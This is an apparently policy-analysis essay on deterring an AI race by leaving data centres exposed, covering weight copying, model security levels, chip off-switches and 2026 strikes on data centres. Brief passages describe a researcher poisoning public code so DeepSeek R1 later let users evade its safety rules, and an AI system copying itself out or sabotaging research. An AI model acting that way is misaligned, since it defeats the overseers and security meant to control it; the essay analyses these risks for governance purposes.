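The fastest breakout is to copy the model's weights, which requires no construction. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A copy kept elsewhere would survive the destruction of the campus that trained the model. Defences against foreign theft would not prevent this, because the owner is making the copy. The rival may never detect the copying, and would have no useful warning even if it did.

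The owner would still need compute to benefit from the model. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has to run AI systems, as well as how capable those systems are. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them would be just enough to hold the trillion weights. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored could therefore run the model, but only on a few tasks at once.

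To see what different amounts of surviving compute would allow, suppose each H100-equivalent can run five AI agents at once. Suppose also that the original training run would take Fairwater Atlanta 100 days, and that a useful improvement needs 5 per cent as much computation. These figures are invented, and the times assume every cluster is equally efficient.

| Surviving compute | Agents at once | Time to improve the model | Time to repeat the training |
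|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 80 | About 660 years | About 13,000 years |
| 23,500, in a 20-megawatt military bunker | 117,500 | About 5 months | About 9 years |
| 100,000, in an undeclared cluster | 500,000 | About 5 weeks | About 2 years |
| 769,000, at a second campus like Fairwater Atlanta | 3.8 million | 5 days | 100 days |

The permitted military bunker could hardly train a leading model from scratch, but it could run more than 100,000 copies of a finished one. If the model were as good as a human scientist, those copies would amount to an enormous research staff. A cap on the bunker's power would therefore restrain its owner much more before the model was finished than afterwards.

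Older models are easier to reproduce. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Fairwater Atlanta could already do 23 such runs each month. A surviving cluster a tenth as fast could do one about every 13 days. Destroying the leading campus might therefore set a country back by a few years of AI progress, but the country would not have to start over.

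Improving an existing model may also suit scattered sites better than training one from scratch. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. Copies of the model at different sites can attempt tasks separately, even if they are a few updates old. Prime Intellect, which specialises in training over the internet, trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way on more than 800 machines or clusters, according to Epoch AI.

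Most of a country's compute would probably survive an attack on one campus. In December 2025 the largest data centre had less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google has about a quarter of the world total, so it would lose about 8 per cent of its own capacity if a site of that size were destroyed. Its remaining sites could run a copy of the model if Google stopped some of its commercial work.

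A rival could destroy a model by bombing one campus only if it struck before the owner had a useful copy elsewhere. The breakout time is therefore at most the length of the training run. If training takes 100 days and the rival recognises the danger on day 60, it has at most 40 days to act.

Even that may be too generous, because developers save copies throughout training. If the rival destroyed the campus on day 90, the owner could load the latest copy onto an undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents and finish the last ten days' work in about 77 days. The attack would delay the model by a little over two months.

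An exposure limit could cap the compute each side keeps outside its exposed campuses, but much of the ordinary AI industry also runs on that compute. Without a cap, a rival trying to stop a nearly finished model would have to disable every cluster that could finish or run it. That would mean attacking hundreds of targets, which Mazarr does not think either country could credibly threaten to do.

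## Keeping models safe from thieves while leaving sites open to attack

A state that cannot destroy every copy of a rival's model might still steal the model, or spoil it during training. Poor security makes both easier, but it also helps terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard model weights against well-funded terrorist groups and ideologically motivated employees, but they also want states to remain able to sabotage each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says security must be "strong enough to prevent proliferation to non-state actors, but weak enough" for states to watch and sabotage one another. It lists how to expose a project only to "the right actors" among its open questions.

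Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops terrorists but not superpowers. They think keeping out the most capable states would take years of extreme effort and drive away talented researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. In their view, a public leak could be much worse than theft by a superpower, because terrorists could use the model to make biological weapons and nobody could take it back.

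It would be hard to set security at just that level. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, plans mainly for a secret non-state project with $1 billion to spend, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for state operations with budgets of up to the same amount. States also have secret expertise and network access built up over decades, so the two threats are not equal. But the gap may narrow as AI makes hacking easier, which Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect.

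### Secrecy, integrity and survival

The conflict is easier to manage if a treaty treats three kinds of protection separately. Secrecy means nobody can copy the weights without permission. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the model or its training. Physical survival means the site keeps working after an attack.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use a similar division from information security, with availability in place of survival. They think market incentives protect availability well, because outages cost companies money. That gives owners a reason to buy backup generators, but not to prepare for missile attacks.

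| Measure | Helps secrecy? | Helps integrity? | Helps the site survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and double-door entrances | Yes | Yes | Against intruders, not missiles |
| Vetting staff, and requiring two people for sensitive tasks | Yes | Yes | Against insiders, not missiles |
| A network with no outside connection | Yes | Yes | Against hackers, if it includes the cooling and power controls |
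| A one-way link that only lets data in | Yes | No | No |
| A one-way link that only lets data out | No | Yes | No |
| A cap on outgoing data | Yes | No | No |
| Shielding against emissions | Yes | No | No |
| Screening training data | No | Yes | No |
| Burial | A little | No | Yes |

Shielding blocks the electromagnetic signals that a spy outside the building might use to work out an encryption key. One-way links protect different things depending on their direction. If data can only enter, a thief cannot send the weights out through the link, but poisoned training data can still come in.

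Burial is the only measure in the table that gives much protection against a missile, so a treaty could ban it and allow the rest. The SL5 draft requires walls, floor and ceiling to form a continuous barrier around the most sensitive areas, but its detailed rules cover break-ins, eavesdropping and radio signals. An owner could probably meet the draft's requirements in a surface building with a thin roof.

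### What it takes to keep out a leading state

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND introduced a scale of five security levels for model weights. Security Level 5, or SL5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed software could run there, and two cleared people would have to be present at all times. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief who had defeated every other defense.

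If that limit were one megabit a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days, compared with 80 seconds over the 100-gigabit link in the earlier example of distributed training.

The same limit would make it hard for the owner to spread a project across several sites. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. If a training step took five seconds and a courier came once a day, the sites would run 17,280 steps between exchanges, about 35 times the 500-step interval mentioned earlier for DiLoCo. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might tolerate daily exchanges, but they call this speculative. Strong secrecy may therefore keep training on one campus, where a rival can attack it, even without a treaty limit on dispersal. The owner could still send a finished model to another site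 by courier.

Much of this protection does not exist yet. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Current chips still rely partly on the security of the computers around them, private firms may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough, and nobody has a reliable way to detect poisoned data. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on 21 experts and finds that data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Defenders have one advantage, it notes, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. People can memorise research ideas, however, and a separate RAND framework for protecting those ideas identifies 44 ways to attack them.

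The American standards agency NIST published a draft analysis of these problems, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in July 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft concentrates on access, management, computing and data storage. Digital security is already becoming a separate subject from protection against bombs.

Finished models are easier to protect than models in training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that would only run trained models, using one-way links, strict separation between systems, and mathematical proofs that critical parts work as specified. RAND says developers could build such sites today with proven technology. Because the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted access, RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response. Comer and Young's *Roadmap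 to Secure Data Centers* (2026) describes an even more restrictive design, meant to withstand state attackers, in which the data centre would have no networking and would be available only intermittently.

### When only missiles are left

Thiergart and colleagues are writing about a company close to automating AI research, the stage at which Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to be most alarmed. If the company closed its site to spies and hackers but left it above ground, a rival would lose most of its less escalatory options but could still launch a missile strike. It would also know less about the project when deciding whether to fire.

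In the earlier example, a rival's project has a 50 per cent chance of becoming dangerous. If theft or covert sabotage would remove the danger six times in ten, and the state would otherwise launch a missile, the chance of a missile strike is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent. If better digital security lets those methods work only one time in ten, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent. An exposure limit still removes the need to strike early, but it does not prevent this increase.

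A state that can steal a copy of its rival's model has less reason to fear the rival's monopoly. Theft would not ease the fear that the model will escape human control, and a second owner would create a second place from which it could leak.

A company could also secure its site against hackers much faster than it could bury the site. The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to activate full protection within six months of deciding to, though the buildings and chips would need years of preparation. Burying a campus would take about 36 months, by the rough estimate used earlier. A rival that relied on hidden code or a bribed engineer might therefore act before the new protection took effect, and a ban on bunkers would not delay that protection.

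Quiet methods would probably remain possible but become less reliable. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. But a rival might not have time for repeated failures. If attempts are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, four give about a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. At 10 per cent each, the rival would need 22 attempts to reach 90 per cent. Each attempt might also teach the owner how to block the next one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that states would eventually run out of ways to sabotage each other.

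Rivals could still put some pressure on a site from outside. Help Net Security lists compute, power, water, data and workforce as resources that a rival could degrade. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report predicting that China would delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Such delays would be much milder than a missile strike, but they would work slowly and have little effect on a site that had stocked up on spares.

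### The cost of leaving weaknesses in place

The alternative is to leave some digital weaknesses unrepaired so that a rival never has to rely on missiles, but other groups could find those weaknesses too. If ten other groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the same weakness, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

In the example above, leaving the weakness open lowered the chance of a missile strike by 25 percentage points. If the weakness also let outsiders steal the model, leaving it open would be worthwhile only if a strike did more than 1.6 times as much harm as the theft (40 ÷ 25). If only 5 per cent of projects became dangerous, instead of 50 per cent, the weakness would lower the chance of a strike by just 2.5 points, and a strike would have to do more than 16 times as much harm as the theft. Someone who expects a strike to start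 a nuclear war might accept either ratio, but someone who expects a stolen model to help cause a pandemic probably would not.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform badly, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. No government would knowingly leave its model open to subversion by a rival, so a weakness that exposes training is hard to accept even if it doesn't let anyone steal the model. Developers can usually detect sabotage by testing the model's performance, but a subverted model might perform well while adding hidden flaws to the software it writes for banks and armed forces.

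Individuals can tamper with training too. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety rules. This was far from stopping a major project, but it shows that security weak enough to let a state tamper with training may also let one person do it.

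Leaving digital weaknesses in place would also make it easier for an AI system to escape. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research. Hendrycks and colleagues fear uncontrolled AI as well as a rival's monopoly, so they have a strong reason to want networks secured.

### Separate rules for digital and physical protection

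The simplest remedy is to restrict bunkers and air defences while letting each side protect its networks as well as it can. This would keep thieves out, but missile strikes would then be the main threat restraining the project.

A treaty could preserve a milder option by leaving the cooling and power controls on a separate, less protected network. A hacker who broke into that network could stop the project but not reach the weights. But terrorists and extortionists could stop it too, and the owner would have a commercial reason to fix every weakness it found. A ban on such fixes would be almost impossible to verify.

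A state that could no longer spy on its rival would also need another way to judge the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied with agreed limits. A report that short could fit within even a very tight limit on outgoing data. They describe the idea as speculative, and both governments would have to trust an inspector that neither could secretly influence.

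### A switch that both sides hold

Joint off-switches might replace the lost options for quiet sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues mention them as a way to make MAIM more stable, without explaining how they would work. Petrie offers a detailed design in which each AI chip contains thousands of small security circuits, each controlling some essential part of the chip's work:

1. A circuit generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to an authoriser.
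2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of computing operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and when none is left the circuit stops working.

The chip doesn't need an "off" signal, which might not reach a shielded building. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of the area of an H100. To unlock the chip without a licence, someone would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic beside them.

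Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence. If licences for a covered campus lasted a week and needed signatures from both the United States and China, either could halt the other's project within a week by refusing to sign. This would be slower than a missile strike, but it would kill nobody, leave little doubt about who was responsible and end when both sides resumed signing.

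The keys themselves would become targets. Anyone who stole both countries' keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of either country's key could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences that last several days would give engineers time to restore a broken connection but would also delay a deliberate halt.

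Such an easy way to stop a project might tempt governments to use it too often, for example during a trade dispute. The victim could retaliate by refusing to sign, but a country that was losing the race might welcome a halt to both projects. The country in the lead would therefore want limits, such as a cap on how many days a year either side could withhold its signature. If those limits were too strict, the switch could not stop a dangerous project for long.

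These switches would also arrive late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the work began in 2027, they would become widespread between roughly mid-2032 and 2035. The millions of AI chips already in use would still lack the switches, so an owner could run a copied model on them.

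A state would also have years to work on chips in its possession. Petrie designed the switch mainly to stop non-state groups, and treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips as a harder test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a more modest standard, under which chips need only show signs of tampering. Inspectors would have to visit the campus to check for them. A state with its own chip industry could make chips without switches, although *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects this to happen slowly enough for others to react.

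If a state disabled the switches, its rival would have to rely on missiles again. The missile threat would be stronger if the campus were still above ground, so an exposure limit could discourage tampering with the switches. The switches, in turn, would give both sides something to use before a missile.

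## Attacks by third parties and the right to withdraw

A data centre left open to one rival's missiles is also open to everyone else's weapons. The United States left the ABM Treaty with Moscow in 2002 for a similar reason. It wanted to defend itself against smaller states and terrorists in ways the treaty did not allow. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres, and some owners responded by hiding or scattering their sites or planning to bury them. An exposure limit would restrict these measures.

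### How the United States left the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either side leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The departing side had to say what the events were. According to ASIL's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, this wording apparently left the decision to withdraw to that side alone, since the treaty contained no way to evaluate that decision.

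President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. The American note, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, made no accusation against Russia and described relations with it as cooperative. It said that other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It named none of them. The September 11 attackers had used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

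Russia's first response to the US decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty was mild. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences. Russia's parliament had already prepared a stronger response. Its April 2000 law approving START II, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), listed US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for leaving START II. Russia renounced START II the day after the ABM Treaty ended. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it had never taken effect, so renouncing it removed no existing limit.

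In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Critics of the withdrawal say it led to these weapons. Its defenders reply that Bush and Putin signed a treaty in May 2002 to cut deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and that New START set a lower limit in 2010. They can also point out that Soviet engineers worked on gliders in the 1980s, when the ABM Treaty was in force.

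The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty caused no immediate arms race, probably because the United States deployed only a few dozen long-range interceptors while Russia had well over a thousand warheads. But it also removed the limit on future American missile defenses, which gave Russia a reason to develop weapons that could evade a larger system.

Russia could respond mildly because its missiles could still get through. A state that buried its leading AI project might take away most of its rival's ability to stop the project, so the rival would have more reason to act before the notice period ended.

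### The 1997 attempt at an exception

The United States had first tried to make room for smaller defences within the ABM Treaty. Iraq had fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, and American forces wanted better protection against them. The treaty allowed defences against short-range missiles but banned giving those defences the ability to stop strategic missiles. It set no speed or range above which a missile counted as strategic.

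In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreements to settle the question. They permitted interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres a second, as long as nobody tested them against a target faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. An intercontinental missile reaches about 7 kilometres a second. The same limits on test targets applied to faster interceptors, but the five countries could not agree that all of these were legal, so each country would decide whether its own were.

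The agreements never took effect. Russia approved them in 2000, but President Clinton did not submit them to the US Senate, where leading Republicans opposed both the limits and the treaty itself. Some also objected to adding three more parties, because more governments would then have to consent to future changes.

The test limits also had a technical weakness, because they restricted the abilities an interceptor had demonstrated, and it may be capable of more. In November 2020 the SM-3 Block IIA, an American interceptor designed to stop intermediate-range missiles, destroyed a target representing an intercontinental missile. No treaty forbade the test by then, but the interceptor's design already gave it much of that ability before the test.

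### The strikes of 2026

Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in March, described earlier, did lasting damage. AWS divides each region into zones of one or more data centres so that customers can survive the loss of a zone. The March attack disrupted one zone in Bahrain, and the loss of a second in April took the whole region offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere by then.

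Iran also threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in the Emirates. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. Iran had therefore found the campus despite the secrecy, even though its intelligence services are far weaker than those of the United States or China.

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) cites a count of at least six centres attacked, and reports that one bombardment cut off fixed internet to about 100,000 homes near Kyiv. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, between 8 and 11 October, and Ukraine hit one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 14 October. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s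 AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites struck that month held about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity and that full repairs could take up to six months.

The strikes' effect on Russian AI is less clear. Yandex trains its models on three supercomputers, all at sites Ukraine hit. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) judged that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three, since soot could have entered through cooling systems that draw in outside air. According to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), Yandex later said the machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. The company has an interest in saying so, and the machines were still offline when it did.

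If Yandex is right, owners can sometimes save the computers after losing the building. Yandex made the announcement 18 days after the first strike. But these machines have a combined peak speed of about 70 petaflops, equivalent to roughly 3,600 Nvidia A100 chips. That is about a thousandth of the computing capacity of the largest AI campus, and nobody could move a gigawatt campus that quickly.

The October strikes also fit poorly with the argument that mutual exposure restrains rivals. Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres while its own were exposed, and President Zelensky called Ukraine's response "mirror-like", according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). But the two countries were already at war, so each had much less to lose from another attack than the United States and China would have in peacetime. Ukraine also keeps a great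 deal of government data abroad with AWS, so Russia had more to lose at home than Ukraine did.

### What the owners did next

Backups were the cheapest remedy. Yandex could not recover 2.84 per cent of the affected cloud data, but customers who had used its backup tools lost no data. Yandex now turns backups on by default. A backup does not keep a service running, though. The owner of a Russian dating app could not reach his backup database after the first strikes because it was also in Yandex's cloud.

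Yandex is also spreading its cloud resources over new, independent sites in several regions, according to ПРАЙМ's *Яндекс восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex did not disclose the location of its newest zone and removed data centres in four regions from its own maps. Industry sources in TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* say that some Russian companies have started moving their computing outside the country, and the article also reports growing interest in data centres in Kazakhstan. Ukrainian companies had already moved servers abroad.

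Burial has made less progress. In late October Russia's digital ministry recommended putting important data centres underground or in bunkers, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground due to attacks*. A regional governor suggested disused coal mines, and Nakanune.ru's *Яндекс признал потерю почти 3% данных в Cloud из-за атак на дата-центры* (2026) reports that the state-controlled company Rostelecom was already working on buried sites. But UA.News cites a forecast of only five to ten underground data centres by 2031, with 5 to 10 megawatts each. That is at most 100 megawatts in total, about a tenth of the New Carlisle campus in Indiana.

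The Emirati plan is larger but still uncertain. Sources described a network of protected sites to Reuters. They expected the first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, to continue with some changes to protect it from air attack. Most of the dispersal would come in later phases. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final design.

Both Yandex and the Emirati planners therefore turned to dispersal, which can protect a project sooner than digging. Neither was responding to a rival in a race for superintelligence. An exposure limit would have forbidden them some sensible responses to an actual attack because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

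### An exception for drones

A treaty could reduce this conflict by allowing defences against drones but not against a major power's missiles. The October strikes suggest some physical basis for this distinction. Modern data centres often have light metal frames, and drones carrying tens of kilograms of explosive can wreck them. Digi24's *De ce sunt centrele de date rusești atât de vulnerabile*, a summary of a Meduza analysis, explains that Soviet-era concrete buildings are much harder targets for these drones, so Russia prefers to attack similar buildings in Ukraine with missiles.

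| Measure | Against long-range drones | Against a major power's missiles | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and cages | Uncertain, and little use if too light | Almost none | Allow |
| Concrete roof up to 30 centimetres thick | Good | Little | Allow |
| Guns and slow interceptor drones | Good, until a large attack overwhelms them | Little, except against slow cruise missiles | Allow, and cap their range |
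| Jammers | Good against drones that navigate by satellite | Some, against missiles that do the same | Allow at low power |
| Short-range air-defence missiles | Good | Some, against cruise missiles | Ban, or allow a few |
| Ballistic-missile interceptors | Wasteful | Some | Ban |
| Burial | Very good | Good | Ban |

If the permitted guns and interceptors stop 90 per cent of incoming drones and an attacker sends 50, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If the concrete roof is also strong enough that only one hit in ten does serious damage, the chance of serious damage falls to 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The guns and the roof contribute equally, since each makes a drone ten times less likely to do serious damage. If the same defences stop only 5 per cent of heavy missiles, and one hit is enough to disable the campus, a rival major power firing two still has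 a 99.75 per cent chance of success, so it keeps its option to strike.

This exception would not protect a site against larger attacks. An attack by 200 drones on the campus in the example would have an 87 per cent chance of doing serious damage. The concrete roof would also not cover the cooling plant or transformers. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones on the night of the third Yandex strike, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Small-arms fire at the drones attacking Yandex did not save the sites. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026) concludes that defences at a single site cannot repel a massed attack and that Russia lacks the resources for a layered system anywhere except Moscow.

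The line between drones and ballistic missiles is easier to draw than the one the 1997 agreements attempted, but this is not true of cruise missiles. A propeller drone flies at roughly 0.05 kilometres a second, while a ballistic missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres reaches about 3 kilometres a second. A cruise missile flies at only about 0.25 kilometres a second, and jet-powered drones are approaching that speed. The Russian Pantsir, one of the main defences against drones, can also engage cruise missiles. Negotiators could limit interceptors by speed and range, but a rival that planned to use cruise missiles would still object to systems like the Pantsir.

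A different difficulty arises if the rival major power would itself prefer to use drones, which are among the less destructive ways to disable a campus from the air. Good defences against drones would leave missiles as the main physical threat, much as strong digital security removes the quieter kinds of sabotage. This might make the rival's threat less believable, but it would also make crises safer. An attacker can deny responsibility for a drone more easily than for a ballistic missile, so if unidentified drones hit a campus during a confrontation, the owner might blame its rival for somebody else's attack. The added safety is probably worth the loss of the drone option.

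The exception would help least against states with missiles. Digi24 says that Iran has recently preferred missiles to drones, and that reliable protection against drones may push an attacker towards missiles. An owner in the Gulf would therefore want ballistic-missile defences too, and those could also stop some Chinese or American missiles. A treaty might allow such defences only outside the parties' territory and only at sites below a fixed computing capacity. The Emirates could then defend ordinary cloud services, but not a campus large enough to house a leading project. The Stargate campus would probably exceed any such limit by 2028, so the exception would not solve the problem that has concerned the Emirates most.

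### A third power outside the agreement

A third state could unsettle an agreement between the United States and China even if neither had broken it. Suppose a war between them would do one of them 100 units of harm, and the exposure limit reduces the yearly chance of such a war from 3 to 1 per cent. The limit then reduces that country's expected harm by 2 units a year. Suppose exposure also raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by a third state by 5 percentage points, and such an attack would do 20 units of harm. This adds 1 unit of expected harm a year, so staying in the agreement makes sense. If the third state acquires better missiles and the increase grows to 15 points, the added harm rises to 3 units a year and the country does better to leave. The United States made roughly this argument about the ABM Treaty in 2001.

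Threatening to destroy a third state's data centres in return may not deter it. Russia has enough missiles to attack any exposed campus, but a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the country is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI, so it would lose much less than either of them in an exchange of attacks on data centres. Its victim would have to threaten something else. Nuclear weapons already provide such a threat against attacks on American or Chinese soil, though they deter attacks on sites abroad less reliably.

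The third state might also build its own leading project inside a bunker. If mutual threats led the United States and China to halve their pace of progress, a state three years behind that kept going at the old pace would catch up in six years. The United States and China would then each want to speed up, or bury their own projects before the third state could threaten them. They could bring the third state into the agreement, but it would have little reason to join unless they offered it something, such as chips, or jointly threatened its project.

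The London Naval Treaty of 1930 dealt with a similar problem by letting a party exceed its limits if construction by a country outside the treaty endangered its security. That party had to notify the others and explain the increase, and they could then make proportionate increases of their own. The 1936 naval treaty, which Japan refused to sign, also had such a clause, and in 1938 its parties used that clause to raise the maximum size of battleships.

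An exposure limit could work the same way. If a third state buried a 200-megawatt AI site, the United States and China could each bury up to 200 megawatts and keep their other large sites exposed. This would be less dangerous than a complete withdrawal. But each would have to show evidence of the third state's bunker, which might reveal its intelligence sources. One of them might also be helping the third state build the bunker. The clause would not cover a state that threatened exposed sites with missiles but had no large AI project of its own.

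### How much notice is enough

Notice gives a rival more time only if the departing state waits until the notice period ends before protecting its project. The following figures use the illustrative breakout times given earlier and a six-month notice period.

| Method of breaking out | Warning if the state gives notice and waits | Warning if it starts in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Burying a campus in 36 months | 42 months | 27 months |
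| Installing stored chips in an existing building in 3 months | 9 months | 1 month |
| Spreading a project across existing sites in 2 weeks | 6.5 months | None |
| Copying a finished model | 6 months | Possibly none |

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty resembles the first row. Construction of the new missile-defence site in Alaska began two days after the treaty ended, and the army installed the first interceptor there in July 2004, 31 months after Bush gave notice, so Russia had plenty of time to decide how to respond. For the other methods, almost all the warning comes from the notice, and a state prepared to cheat has little reason to give notice.

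A state could also start a 100-day training run after giving notice and finish it well before the six-month notice period ended. The treaty should therefore keep inspections and limits on linked sites in force until the last day. It should also ban preparations that would let a state protect its project as soon as the limits expired, such as digging tunnels for unspecified future use.

A long notice period is itself dangerous, because the rival learns exactly when its chance to attack will begin to close. The rival might decide, as in the earlier example of the unfinished bunker, that it would lose less by attacking at once than by waiting. A shorter period would leave less time for diplomacy without removing the motive to attack early.

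A government whose data centres are already under attack would not wait six months to defend them. It might withdraw illegally, or claim that its emergency measures fell within an exception. A treaty could provide for this by setting shorter notice for measures that the owner can easily reverse. After an attack, for instance, a party could be allowed to place mobile air defences at the damaged site for 60 days if it told the other side within 24 hours. It would still have to give at least a year's notice before burying a campus or linking new ones, since a rival would struggle to make it undo either.

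Even the temporary air defences could cause trouble in a crisis, because a battery that stops a third state's missiles may also stop the rival's. The rival would have to accept the owner's explanation for 60 days, and might be more willing to if the damage were visible from space and the battery stayed at the attacked site.
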